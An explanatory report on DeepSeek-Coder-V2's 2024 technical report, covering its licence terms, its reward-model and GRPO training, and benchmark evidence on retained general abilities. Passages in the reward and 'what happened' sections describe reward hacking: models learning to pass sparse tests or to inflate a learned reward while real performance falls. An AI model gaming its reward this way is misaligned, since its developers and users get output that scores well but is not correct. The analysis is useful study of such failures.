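# The DeepSeek-Coder-V2 Technical Report (June 2024) and Its Alignment Claims

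## What DeepSeek released and on what terms

DeepSeek-Coder-V2 is a family of large language models for writing, completing and repairing code. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that Liang Wenfeng founded in 2023, published it in June 2024 with a 19-page technical report by Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2024), *DeepSeek-Coder-V2*. The models are open-weight, which means anyone can download the trained parameters (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and run the models on their own machines.

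A company that hosts a chat service can filter requests, change the model or close an account, but it has no such control over a copy of the model that someone else has downloaded. DeepSeek's work on the model before release and the terms it attached therefore matter more than they would for a hosted service. Zhu and colleagues describe an "alignment" stage after the main training and state that the model kept its general language ability despite heavy training on code. They report no safety test results.

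### The model

The family comes in two sizes, with 236 billion and 16 billion parameters. Both use a mixture-of-experts design, in which many layers contain a large number of small sub-networks, called "experts", and a learned router sends each token (a word or a piece of one) to a few of them. The large model uses 21 billion parameters per token, and the small one, called Lite, uses 2.4 billion. This takes less computation than using every parameter, but it doesn't save memory, because all the experts have to be loaded. DeepSeek specifies eight graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each to run the large model at its normal precision. A well-equipped home computer can hold a compressed copy of Lite, which takes up 17 gigabytes.

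Zhu and colleagues built DeepSeek-Coder-V2 from an intermediate checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training) of DeepSeek-V2, the company's general-purpose model of May 2024. The checkpoint had been trained on 4.2 trillion tokens, about half of the 8.1 trillion used for the finished DeepSeek-V2. They then continued pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token, on another 6 trillion tokens. This new data was 60% source code, 10% mathematics and 30% natural language, with the natural language taken directly from DeepSeek-V2's training data.

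The code collection holds only 1.17 trillion tokens, from GitHub and from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Code made up 60 percent of the 6 trillion tokens, or 3.6 trillion, so training presumably went over the collection about three times, though the report doesn't give that figure. The model supports 338 programming languages, up from 86 in the company's previous code model, and can take in 128,000 tokens at once, up from 16,000.

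In mid-2024, the large model nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o on short programming problems but fell well behind it on more realistic software work. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems graded by automated tests, it scored 90.2%, between GPT-4 Turbo (88.2%) and GPT-4o (91.0%). SWE-bench is much closer to a programmer's job, since the model gets a real codebase and a description of a problem and has to write a patch that fixes it. There the large model scored 12.7%, making it the first open model above 10%, while GPT-4o scored 26.7% and Lite scored 0%. Zhu and colleagues attribute the shortfall to weak instruction-following. Both scores are now dated, as the strongest models in late 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

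### The licence

DeepSeek released the code and the models under different licences. The model's Hugging Face page lists the MIT License, a very permissive software licence, for the code repository and a separate "Model License" for the models. The model licence is the DeepSeek License Agreement 1.0 of 23 October 2023. The licence file in Ollama's *deepseek-coder-v2* package, a copy of the weights for use on personal computers, has that heading. The split is easy to miss, since the repository's entry in the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms, *DeepSeek-Coder-V2*, lists only "mit" and points to the file that covers the code.

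Clause 2 of the agreement (DeepSeek, 2023) gives every user a perpetual, worldwide, royalty-free and irrevocable copyright licence to copy, adapt, sublicense and distribute the model. Clause 3 adds a patent licence, which ends if the user sues anyone on the ground that the model infringes a patent. Under clause 6, DeepSeek claims no rights in the model's output, and the user is responsible for it.

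In return the user accepts Attachment A, a list of eleven barred uses:

- anything that breaks an applicable law or infringes a third party's lawful rights
- military use of any kind
- exploiting or harming minors
- spreading verifiably false information in order to harm others
- producing content that is "inappropriate" under applicable regulation
- generating or spreading personal data without authorisation, or for unreasonable use
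- defaming or harassing people
- fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights or create binding obligations
- discriminating against or harming people on the basis of their social behaviour or personality
- exploiting a group's vulnerabilities, such as age or disability, to distort behaviour in a harmful way
- discriminating on the basis of legally protected characteristics

Some of these restrictions apply only if the user intends harm, but the restriction on military use has no such condition. Read literally, it would cover an army's payroll software as well as its weapons.

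Under clause 4a, anyone who distributes the model or offers it as a hosted service must include the license's use restrictions in their own agreement as an "enforceable provision" and tell recipients about them. Under clause 5, they must also require their users to comply. They may release their own modifications under other terms, as long as those terms keep the restrictions.

The use restrictions in Attachment A also apply more widely than a programmer used to ordinary software licences might expect, because of how DeepSeek defines "Derivatives of the Model". The definition covers fine-tuned copies and any other model created by transferring patterns from this model's *output* to make the other model perform similarly. DeepSeek gives training on synthetic data as an example. If a company has DeepSeek-Coder-V2 write 100,000 solved exercises and trains an unrelated network on them so that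 it codes in the same way, that network is a derivative. Attachment A then applies to the network and to the company's customers, even though the network contains none of the original parameters.

### "Unrestricted commercial use"

Zhu and colleagues list among their main contributions a public release "under a permissive license, allowing for both research and unrestricted commercial use". Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had used nearly the same phrase in January, in *DeepSeek-Coder*, about the previous generation of code models.

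"Unrestricted" is accurate if it means only that DeepSeek placed no extra restrictions on commercial use. The licence sets no fee and no limit on revenue or number of users, and it does not require a business to register or ask permission. Its terms are no stricter for a business than for a hobbyist.

Most readers would take "unrestricted commercial use" to mean that the license places no limits on commercial users, which is wrong because the restrictions in Attachment A apply to them too. A defence contractor cannot use the model for military work at any price. Using software to issue binding contracts with no person involved would conflict with the eighth item, and a firm that resells access must hold its own customers to the same restrictions. DeepSeek is more careful on the model's page, where it writes that the series "supports commercial use" and leaves out "unrestricted".

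The Decoder's *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* article, a news report on the launch, said that the model had an open-source licence and could be used commercially "without restrictions". Both claims are wrong, because the DeepSeek License rules out some uses. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, does not accept licences that rule out fields of use, and the European Open Source AI Index's *DeepSeek-Coder* entry accordingly marks the licence as not approved by the Initiative. A user, JLouisBiz, made the same complaint on the model's discussion page. The post, *Please make it truly Open Source or remove the misleading statements*, goes through the agreement clause by clause, using an analysis credited to "DeepSeek itself" (apparently the company's own chatbot).

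### What the licence can do in practice

In clause 7 of the licence, DeepSeek reserves the right to restrict use that violates the licence, "remotely or otherwise". It is hard to see how this could work on a downloaded file. BigCode, the research collaboration behind the open code model StarCoder, put the same clause in StarCoder's licence, but acknowledges in its FAQ that the model has no built-in mechanism for remote restriction. It adds that if someone hosts the model behind an interface, the host can only revoke a customer's access key. DeepSeek can likewise cut off customers of its own service, but it can't stop someone from running Lite on a disconnected computer, and it would have no way of knowing what that person asked for.

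DeepSeek would have to enforce the licence's use restrictions in court. Clause 14 puts the agreement under Chinese law and gives exclusive jurisdiction to the courts where DeepSeek's Hangzhou company is based. The company could sue a user there, but if the user were abroad and had no assets in China, it would probably also need a foreign court to enforce the judgment. A judge would also have to decide whether a user who violates Attachment A loses the right to use the model or merely owes damages. The licence leaves this unclear, because the copyright grant is irrevocable but also "subject to" the licence's terms, and no clause ends the grant after such a violation. BigCode handled this better by stating explicitly that compliance with its restrictions is a condition of the grant.

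The pass-on duty in DeepSeek's clause 4a has a similar weakness. The clause repeats, almost word for word, a sentence from Open RAIL-M, an earlier licence with use restrictions from BigScience, the research workshop that BigCode's licence grew out of. Mitchell (2023), in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, a lawyer's reading of that licence, points out that the sentence creates a duty to make the restrictions enforceable but no clear duty to enforce them, and does not settle who may enforce them. In Mitchell's example, one developer releases a model, a second company improves it, and somebody uses the improved version to harass Mitchell online. Mitchell could not tell from the text whether the victim or the original developer could sue the harasser, or whether the second company would have to. DeepSeek's agreement leaves the same questions open. Mitchell suggests that a stronger licence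 could oblige companies down the line to enforce the terms and report suspected violations, and could let the people harmed sue directly, but DeepSeek's agreement has none of these provisions.

The restrictions still have some value, though they are least effective against the users of greatest concern. As Mitchell also notes, a credible legal threat deters people who read the terms and have something to lose. A large software firm with a legal department, for example, will probably keep DeepSeek-Coder-V2 out of its military contracts.

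Other clauses move risk from DeepSeek to the user. In Clause 9, DeepSeek acknowledges that the model may contain personal information and copyrighted works. The user becomes an "independent personal information processor", responsible for finding a lawful basis for handling that information and for any consequences. This duty is awkward for someone who only downloaded the weights, because DeepSeek did not publish the training data and the user has no list of whose information the model may contain. Clauses 10 and 11 add the usual disclaimers of warranty and liability.

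Attachment A doesn't mention malware, hacking or attacks on computer systems, which is the most striking thing about it for a code model. By contrast, item (c) of the list that BigCode attached to StarCoder's licence forbids generating or spreading malware, such as ransomware, or any other content meant to harm electronic systems. The two lists also differ in several other places.

| Use | DeepSeek License | StarCoder's OpenRAIL-M |
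|---|---|---|
| Malware and harm to electronic systems | No item | Item (c) |
| Military use | Barred entirely | No item |
| Content "inappropriate" under regulation | Barred | No item |
| Publishing machine-made text or code without a label | No item | Item (f) |
| Impersonating people to deceive | No item | Item (h) |
| Fully automated decisions that affect legal rights | Barred | Allowed with a clear notice, except in justice, policing, immigration and asylum |
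| Replacing professional medical advice | No item | Item (m) |

DeepSeek's licence has no malware restriction, apparently because DeepSeek worked from the older wording of BigScience's general licence. BigCode adapted that licence for a code model and says malware was the only restriction it added. It did so in May 2023, according to the OECD's *BigCode OpenRAIL-M License Agreement* catalogue entry, five months before the date on DeepSeek's text. DeepSeek did edit the list of restrictions, since the military item is in neither BigCode's list nor its account of its changes, so someone at the company was thinking about which uses to bar.

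The gap between the two licences matters very little for a ransomware gang. Extortion by malware is a crime nearly everywhere, so DeepSeek's general bar on unlawful use already covers it, and a gang is unlikely to follow a licence anyway. DeepSeek's ban on military use would cover an army's hacking unit. The gap matters more where local law is weak or missing. BigCode lists specific banned uses partly because some countries lack laws against some of the harms on its list, while a contract term is the same everywhere. For example, writing working malware without using it may be legal in some places, where StarCoder's licence still forbids it but DeepSeek's probably doesn't.

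### The move to MIT

DeepSeek soon gave up this kind of licence for its new models. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. With it, DeepSeek (2025) announced a "License Update" that put both code and weights under the MIT License and explicitly allowed users to train other models on the outputs. The MIT License requires users to keep a copyright notice and little else, and it has no list of barred uses. A contributor to the Open Source Initiative's forum, in the thread *DeepSeek-R1*, noted the contrast with V2 and V3, whose weights were still under the DeepSeek License. DeepSeek later used the MIT License for the March 2025 update of V3 and for V4 in April 2026. The V4 model card (DeepSeek, 2026) sets terms of service for customers of the hosted version and gives only the MIT License for the downloadable one. The phrase "unrestricted commercial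 use" was written about DeepSeek-Coder-V2, but it fits these later models far better.

DeepSeek does not appear to have applied the change retroactively. The history of the licence file for the July 2024 version (0724) shows a single upload by DeepSeek (2024), on 5 September 2024. The European Open Source AI Index still listed the weights under the DeepSeek License in December 2025, and a copy of DeepSeek's project page also states that use of the models is "subject to the Model License". On that evidence, the old terms still apply to DeepSeek-Coder-V2. They have lost most of their practical effect, though, because anyone who objects to Attachment A can download a newer and stronger DeepSeek model without it.

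In December 2026 the company also addressed misuse by setting conditions on which weights it will publish. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), DeepSeek will rate each new model separately in four areas of risk, including cyberattacks. A model that is weaker in an area than the best available open-weight model can be released under ordinary procedures. One that matches or beats that model needs further analysis, mitigation and approval. If a model reaches the level of the leading closed models, DeepSeek will publish the weights only with documented evidence of a safety margin. Testers must also try the model without the hosted service's filters, since those do not come with the downloaded weights.

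ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) notes that the policy relies on expert judgment without fixed numerical limits. The policy also does not commit DeepSeek to publishing its full safety-margin analyses for the top tier. Still, it would have been a real hurdle in 2024. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 beat every open model that Zhu and colleagues compared it with at code generation, so if coding skill carries over to attacking computers, a rule like this one might well have put the model in the middle tier.

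## How the model was aligned

A model that has only been pre-trained continues text, so it may follow a programming question with an answer or with more questions. Zhu and colleagues use "alignment" for everything they did after pre-training to turn such a model into DeepSeek-Coder-V2 Instruct, the version that follows requests. They fine-tuned it on examples and then applied reinforcement learning. In AI safety, the word usually covers more, including whether a system avoids causing harm.

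### Supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, a model trains on example instructions paired with good answers. Zhu and colleagues took 20,000 code examples and 30,000 mathematics examples from the data for DeepSeek's earlier code and mathematics models. They added a sample of DeepSeek-V2's instruction data to preserve general ability, but they don't give the sample's size. The full dataset contained 300 million tokens.

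Training ran for 1 billion tokens, or about 3.3 passes over the set. Each batch contained 1 million tokens, so there were about 1,000 updates. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, rose over the first 100 steps and then followed a cosine curve, with a stated initial value of 5 × 10⁻⁶. This stage was small compared with the 6 trillion tokens of continued pre-training. The small Lite model was also trained to fill gaps in code during this stage, so that it could still complete code in an editor afterwards.

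The sample from DeepSeek-V2 was probably large. If the 50,000 code and mathematics examples had made up the whole 300-million-token set, they would have averaged 6,000 tokens each, which is very long for a question and answer. At a more ordinary 1,000 tokens each, they would total 50 million tokens, leaving 250 million for the general data. Any examples of declining a harmful request would most likely have come from that sample, but Zhu and colleagues do not say whether it contained any.

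### The reward

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, so it does not need examples. A scoring method gives each answer a reward, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Zhu and colleagues collected about 40,000 prompts for this, all related to code or mathematics. The code prompts came with test cases, and the mathematics prompts had known answers for checking solutions.

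The simplest reward for code is the compiler signal, which is 1 if a program passes all its tests and 0 if it doesn't. Zhu and colleagues worried that some prompts had too few tests for this to be reliable. Suppose a prompt asks for a function that recognises prime numbers, and the tests cover only 2, 7 and 8. A program that accepts 2 and every odd number would pass all three tests and get a reward of 1, even though it wrongly accepts 9.

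DeepSeek used the compiler's results to train a reward model, a separate model that predicts how good an answer is, and used its scores to guide the reinforcement learning. The mathematics model in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) was trained with the same kind of reward model, which learned from judgments of which answers were correct.

Zhu and colleagues say only that a reward model trained on the noisy verdicts gives a more robust signal that generalises better than the raw verdicts. A plausible explanation is that other prompts have fuller tests, which programs with similar shortcuts will usually fail. The reward model can learn this pattern and give the faulty prime checker a lower score, even though it passed. Its scores also vary by degree, so it can separate a program with one small slip from a hopeless one.

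Zhu and colleagues report that the reward model "clearly outperforms" the raw compiler signal, and they used the reward model in all their later experiments. Their evidence is a graph that compares the two signals on two in-house test sets, Leetcode and Leetcode-zh, named after a website of programming puzzles.

The comparison is decent evidence for choosing the reward model on puzzles of this type. But the DeepSeek-Coder-V2 Technical Report doesn't give the number of problems in either set, the number of tests for each training prompt, or whether repeated runs agreed. Neither set shows whether the gain carries over to work in a large codebase. The report also doesn't say how often the reward model was wrong, or whether its advantage came from correcting wrong compiler verdicts or from giving graded scores. The comparison also omits an obvious third option, writing more tests and keeping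 the compiler signal.

### From scores to updates

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, turns these scores into updates to the model. The older standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains an extra model called a critic to predict how much reward to expect, so that an answer gets credit only for exceeding the prediction. The critic is usually about as large as the model being trained, so it takes a lot of memory and compute. GRPO replaces the critic's prediction with the average reward of several answers sampled for the same prompt.

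For a prompt $q$ with $G$ sampled answers $o_1, \dots, o_G$ and rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token in the answer receives this same advantage. Token $t$ of answer $i$ then contributes the term

$$\ell_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right]$$

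Training averages these terms over the $n_i$ tokens of each answer, averages the results over the group, and adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to maximise the expected value:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{\ell_{i,1}+\dots+\ell_{i,n_i}}{n_i}\right]$$

The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the model's current probability for token $t$ divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. Raising the current probability increases $J$ if the advantage is positive, and lowering it increases $J$ if the advantage is negative. The clip stops these changes from increasing $J$ further once the ratio has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from 1 in one round. The last term, weighted by $\beta$, penalises the model $\pi_\theta$ for differing from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the fine-tuned model that reinforcement learning started from.

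Suppose the model writes four programs for one prompt, and the reward model scores them 0.9, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.8. The mean is 0.55 and the standard deviation is about 0.32.

| Program | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.35 | 1.09 |
| B | 0.4 | −0.15 | −0.47 |
| C | 0.1 | −0.45 | −1.41 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.78 |

Training makes A and D more likely and B and C less likely. A score counts only relative to the others in its group, so in a weaker group B's 0.4 could have been the top score and earned a positive advantage.

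Now suppose all four programs fail their tests. The compiler signal gives four zeros, each program's score equals the average, and the reward contributes no gradient. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call such a group silent. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of $G$ attempts is silent with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For a problem that it solves 5% of the time, 66% of groups of eight are silent. Bay and Yearick put the rate at 44% for groups of that size across a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems. With 64 attempts per prompt, the number used in *DeepSeekMath*, the rate for the same 5% problem would fall below 4%. Zhu and colleagues don't state their group size, or the learning rate and number of steps for their reinforcement learning, so nobody can work out how much silent groups would have affected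 their training.

A reward model avoids most of this loss because it still ranks four programs that all fail. If the scores are 0.12, 0.10, 0.09 and 0.11, the advantages are about 1.34, −0.45, −1.34 and 0.45, as large as in the first example, because the formula divides by a tiny standard deviation. This is useful when the top program really is closest to a solution, but if the differences are noise, training makes equally large updates in a random direction. A textbook-style survey, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), warns that dividing by a small standard deviation can make the gradients unstable.

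Zhu and colleagues chose GRPO because it was effective and used fewer resources than PPO. DeepSeek later compared the two methods on DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite. *DeepSeek-R1*, the company's paper on its reasoning model, reports that PPO did considerably worse than GRPO on a mathematics benchmark when one of PPO's settings was left at its usual default, but nearly as well once that setting was carefully tuned. So GRPO's advantage is mostly that it saves memory and tuning, which is roughly what Zhu and colleagues had claimed.

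*DeepSeekMath* compared its 7-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning by sampling many answers to each question. After training, the most common answer was right more often, but the share of questions with at least one right answer did not rise. The paper concludes that training made the model more consistent on problems it could already solve, without adding to its fundamental abilities. The same may be true of DeepSeek-Coder-V2, though its technical report includes no such test.

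### What happened to the method

DeepSeek dropped the reward model for code within six months. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (December 2024) describes rewarding solutions to LeetCode problems using compiler feedback on test cases, on the grounds that rule-based checks are "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". In January 2025, *DeepSeek-R1* ruled out neural reward models for all reasoning tasks, both because retraining them takes resources and because of reward hacking, in which a model learns to produce whatever scores well, regardless of its quality.

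That paper's evidence for reward hacking is indirect, because it comes from a reward model for helpfulness in general conversation. In one training run, the helpfulness reward kept climbing while performance on Codeforces, a programming competition site, fell. DeepSeek-Coder-V2's reward model was instead trained on test results, and nobody has shown that DeepSeek-Coder-V2 learned to exploit it. The paper does show that DeepSeek no longer trusted learned rewards for this work once it trained at a larger scale.

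The 2024 result and the 2025 decision can both be right. A reward model is most useful when tests are incomplete, and DeepSeek worked to improve its tests. Its researchers gathered 7,655 competition problems to build example solutions for R1, and had an earlier model write programs that generate test inputs. They discarded tests that known correct solutions failed and kept sets of tests that caught known incorrect ones. Longer training also gives a model more chances to exploit a flaw in its reward. The researchers used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps of R1's final training stage because they found that using them for more steps could lead to reward hacking.

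DeepSeek kept GRPO itself, but other researchers found two biases in its normalisation (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*). Both follow from the formulas above.

The first bias comes from dividing by the length of the answer. If two wrong programs have the same advantage but one is ten times longer, each of its tokens receives a tenth of the penalty. Training therefore favours longer answers among wrong ones and shorter answers among correct ones. The second comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to prompts where nearly every attempt succeeds or nearly every attempt fails. The corrected version, Dr. GRPO, removes both divisions. In the paper's experiments, it stopped wrong answers from growing longer and kept reasoning performance about the same, so the length bias seems mainly to have wasted tokens.

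It is less clear how much the second bias matters. Bay and Yearick prove that, with pass-or-fail rewards, an evenly split group still produces the largest update, other things being equal. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for practitioners, therefore overstates the bias for such rewards when it describes GRPO as giving its strongest signal on almost-decided prompts and very little on contested ones. By Bay and Yearick's formula, a group with one success in eight gets about two-thirds of the weight of an even split under GRPO, and 44% without the division by the standard deviation. In their simulated training run, the extra weight helped, because GRPO made progress on the hardest prompts where Dr. GRPO stalled.

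*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) describes another distortion that would remain if the division by the standard deviation were dropped, since the division only rescales it. Only groups with at least one success and one failure provide a training signal, which skews the average success rate of the groups that count. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, any such group of eight answers has a success rate of at least 12.5%. The baseline is then too high, and a rare correct answer gets too little credit. These results are for pass-or-fail rewards and apply only loosely to DeepSeek-Coder-V2, whose reward model gave graded scores. The length bias would apply in full if Zhu and colleagues used the published formula unchanged.

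### "Human preferences"

In their introduction, Zhu and colleagues write that they used GRPO to align the model's behaviour "with human preferences". In the next sentence, they explain that the preference data for code came from "compiler feedback and test cases". The preference data for mathematics came from answer keys. They never describe human raters, although "human preferences" in reinforcement learning usually come from people comparing answers. DeepSeek used the phrase just as loosely in *DeepSeek-R1*, where a reward model was meant to capture human preferences about helpfulness but was trained on pairs of answers that another DeepSeek model had judged.

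The claim can fairly be read as using test results to stand in for a preference that nearly every user has. Someone who asks a code model for a function wants one that works, and passing tests is good evidence that it does. A person comparing two programs would often prefer the one that runs, and a compiler can check this more cheaply and consistently than a human rater.

Users care about more than whether code passes its tests. They also want it to be readable and secure, and to do what they asked without unnecessary changes to the file. A function that puts a visitor's input directly into a database query can pass every ordinary test and still let an attacker read the whole database. Tests also can't show whether a program should have been written at all, since a working keylogger would pass its tests.

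Zhu and colleagues describe no reward for harmlessness. For comparison, DeepSeek trained a separate safety reward model for R1 on 106,000 prompts, with responses labelled safe or unsafe. The reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-Coder-V2 Instruct, as described, did not directly reward the model for refusing harmful requests, though it may have learned to refuse some of them during fine-tuning.

It would be more accurate to describe the model as optimised for correctness on code and mathematics, and Zhu and colleagues come close to conceding this. They attribute DeepSeek-V2 Chat's slightly better results on some tests of open-ended conversation to its "general-purpose alignment stage", which implies that the coding model's own stage was narrower.

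In their conclusion, Zhu and colleagues blame the low SWE-bench score on weak instruction-following. They call this a "significant gap" compared with leading models such as GPT-4 Turbo and say that they will focus on closing it. The reward may be part of the cause. Tests detect a broken instruction only if breaking it changes the program's output, so ignoring a request to leave the other functions alone or to explain the change in two sentences would usually not have affected the compiler feedback. Zhu and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the fine-tuning data could be just as much to blame.

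## Whether general abilities were kept

Code and mathematics made up 70% of the data for continued pre-training and all of the prompts for reinforcement learning, so DeepSeek-Coder-V2 could easily have become worse at everything else. Zhu and colleagues write in their abstract that the model improved a lot in coding and mathematical reasoning "while maintaining comparable performance in general language tasks". DeepSeek told its customers much the same thing in its *Change Log* (2026), where the entry for 14 June 2024 describes the model's general capabilities as "on par with" those of the 17 May version of DeepSeek-V2 Chat.

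To preserve general abilities, DeepSeek relied on natural language data in continued pre-training (1.8 trillion tokens, or 30% of the total) and general examples in fine-tuning.

### Why a model forgets

A language model stores all its abilities in the same parameters. Each training step changes those parameters to predict the current batch of text better, without protecting what the model learned from earlier text. Over many steps, new learning can overwrite the old, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

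*Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (Wang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) derives an extreme version of this for a simplified one-layer model. If that model trains only on new facts, its final state depends only on those facts, whatever it knew before. If old data is mixed in, so that new data makes up a share $\alpha$ of the total, the model's associations for each word settle near a blend of $\alpha$ parts new and $1-\alpha$ parts old. Researchers call this replay, and *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) describes it as the most widely adopted defence against forgetting.

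Mixing in about 30% old data seems to reduce forgetting without stopping it. In *Replay on Demand*, Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) continued pre-training a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on German text. The model lost an average of 5.0 points across four groups of general tests when trained on German alone, and 2.3 points when 32% of the data was old. They ran each setting only once, on roughly 12 billion tokens, a five-hundredth of what DeepSeek used, so the numbers don't transfer directly to a model trained on code.

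The pattern of losses may transfer better to DeepSeek-Coder-V2. In a 12-billion-parameter model, Thede and colleagues found that including a fixed share of old data reduced forgetting overall but didn't change which kinds of knowledge suffered most. General knowledge from the web was among the most easily forgotten, while material like mathematics textbooks was retained well. This suggests that DeepSeek-Coder-V2 would reason as well as before but be less reliable on facts.

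### The large model's scores

Zhu and colleagues compared DeepSeek-Coder-V2 Instruct with DeepSeek-V2 Chat on ten benchmarks with fixed answers. The scores below are percentages for the 236-billion-parameter models.

| Benchmark | What it tests | DeepSeek-V2 Chat | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 Instruct | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | Multi-step reasoning puzzles | 79.7 | 83.9 | +4.2 |
| C-Eval | Chinese exams in many subjects | 78.0 | 79.4 | +1.4 |
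| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects | 78.1 | 79.2 | +1.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science questions | 92.3 | 92.8 | +0.5 |
| ARC-Easy | Easier school science questions | 98.1 | 97.4 | −0.7 |
| CMMLU | Chinese exams, including China-specific topics | 81.6 | 80.9 | −0.7 |
| AGIEval | Admission and qualification exams | 61.4 | 60.0 | −1.4 |
| CLUEWSC | Working out what a Chinese pronoun refers to | 89.9 | 85.9 | −4.0 |
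| TriviaQA | Trivia questions | 86.7 | 82.3 | −4.4 |
| NaturalQuestions | Factual questions typed into Google | 53.4 | 47.5 | −5.9 |

Four scores rise and six fall, for an average loss of about one point. "Comparable" describes that average fairly but fits the individual results less well, because the model got better at reasoning puzzles and worse at recalling facts. On TriviaQA, its share of wrong answers rose by a third, from 13.3% to 17.7%.

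MMLU and C-Eval also require knowledge, and scores on both rose slightly. Both are multiple-choice exams, so a model with partial knowledge can often reason its way to the right option, whereas on TriviaQA it has to produce the answer itself. This may be why the loss of knowledge barely shows in the exam scores.

Zhu and colleagues also ran four tests of open-ended answers, with GPT-4 as the judge. The score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, rose from 41.6 to 65.0, by far the biggest change in the comparison. They point out that a substantial share of its questions involve code, mathematics and reasoning, so the rise is weak evidence about general ability. Scores on the other three tests fell slightly: AlpacaEval 2.0 from 38.9 to 36.9, MT-Bench from 8.97 to 8.77 out of 10, and the Chinese AlignBench from 7.91 to 7.84. They attribute DeepSeek-V2 Chat's small leads on these three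 tests to its broader alignment stage.

### Lite

The split is sharper in the 16-billion-parameter models. Compared with DeepSeek-V2-Lite Chat, Lite gained 13.1 points on BBH (48.1 to 61.2) and 4.4 on MMLU (55.7 to 60.1), but lost 5.7 on TriviaQA (65.2 to 59.5) and 4.7 on NaturalQuestions (35.5 to 30.8). Six of the ten scores rose and four fell, and the average change was −0.2. All four open-ended scores rose, including Arena-Hard, which went from 11.4 to 38.1.

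Lite's worst result is on AGIEval, where its score fell from 42.8 to 28.7. Zhu and colleagues don't discuss this drop. Most AGIEval questions are multiple-choice with four or five options, so 28.7 is not far above guessing. I doubt Lite forgot that much exam material, because it improved on MMLU and C-Eval. AGIEval was the only one of the ten benchmarks that they ran without worked examples in the prompt. On such a test, a model can lose marks for answering in an unexpected format even when it knows the answer. My best guess is that something like this happened, but there are no published transcripts that would confirm it or rule it out.

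Zhu and colleagues give no error bars, but scores on TriviaQA, NaturalQuestions and CLUEWSC fell by between 3.5 and 5.9 points at both model sizes, which is unlikely to be chance. The usual NaturalQuestions test set also has 3,610 questions, enough to keep the sampling error of each score below one point. The small changes on MT-Bench could be chance, since that test has only 80 conversations.

### The web-data explanation

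Zhu and colleagues attribute Coder-V2-Lite's lower scores on knowledge-heavy tests like TriviaQA mainly to "the relatively smaller amount of web data used during pre-training". Their token counts allow a rough check. Both code models trained on 4.2 trillion tokens of DeepSeek-V2's corpus before the switch to code and another 1.8 trillion afterwards, or 6.0 trillion in total. The large DeepSeek-V2 trained on 8.1 trillion, so the explanation fits the large code model, which got about a quarter less. But DeepSeek-V2-Lite trained on only 5.7 trillion, slightly less than Coder-V2-Lite, so the explanation fails for the model they offered it for.

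DeepSeek-V2's corpus was itself a mixture, which complicates the comparison. On the model card for DeepSeek-V2 Chat, DeepSeek reports that the base model scored 48.8% on the HumanEval programming problems and 79.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It could hardly have reached those scores without code and mathematics in its training data. If a fraction $n$ of the corpus was natural language, each code model was trained on $(4.2n + 1.8)$ trillion tokens of natural language, the large general model on $8.1n$ trillion, and the small general model on $5.7n$ trillion.

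The large code model was trained on less natural language than its general counterpart if $n$, the natural-language share of the general models' training data, was above 0.46, which seems likely for a general-purpose model. If DeepSeek used the same mixture for both sizes, Lite was trained on more natural language than DeepSeek-V2-Lite whatever the value of $n$, because the reverse would require $n$ to exceed 1.2, and a share cannot exceed 1.

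The explanation could still be partly right if much of the 1.8 trillion tokens repeated text the model had already seen, since models learn less from repeated text. Otherwise, it is more likely that training on 4.2 trillion tokens of code and mathematics made the model forget some facts, or that code took up more of a small model's limited capacity.

### Two branches of one model

"Maintaining" suggests a comparison of the model before and after its training on code, but Zhu and colleagues give no scores for the checkpoint they started from. DeepSeek-V2 continued separately from that checkpoint for another 3.9 trillion tokens.

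The 5.9-point gap on NaturalQuestions may therefore mean that the code model lost facts the checkpoint had learned, or that DeepSeek-V2 learned those facts after the split, in which case the code model lost nothing. Anyone judging whether 30% old data is enough needs to know which happened, though the gap affects a user who wants correct answers the same way in either case.

The gains are ambiguous too, because both code models trained on 10.2 trillion tokens in total, compared with 8.1 trillion for the large general model and 5.7 trillion for the small one. Some of Lite's improvement in reasoning may come from training on 79% more tokens.

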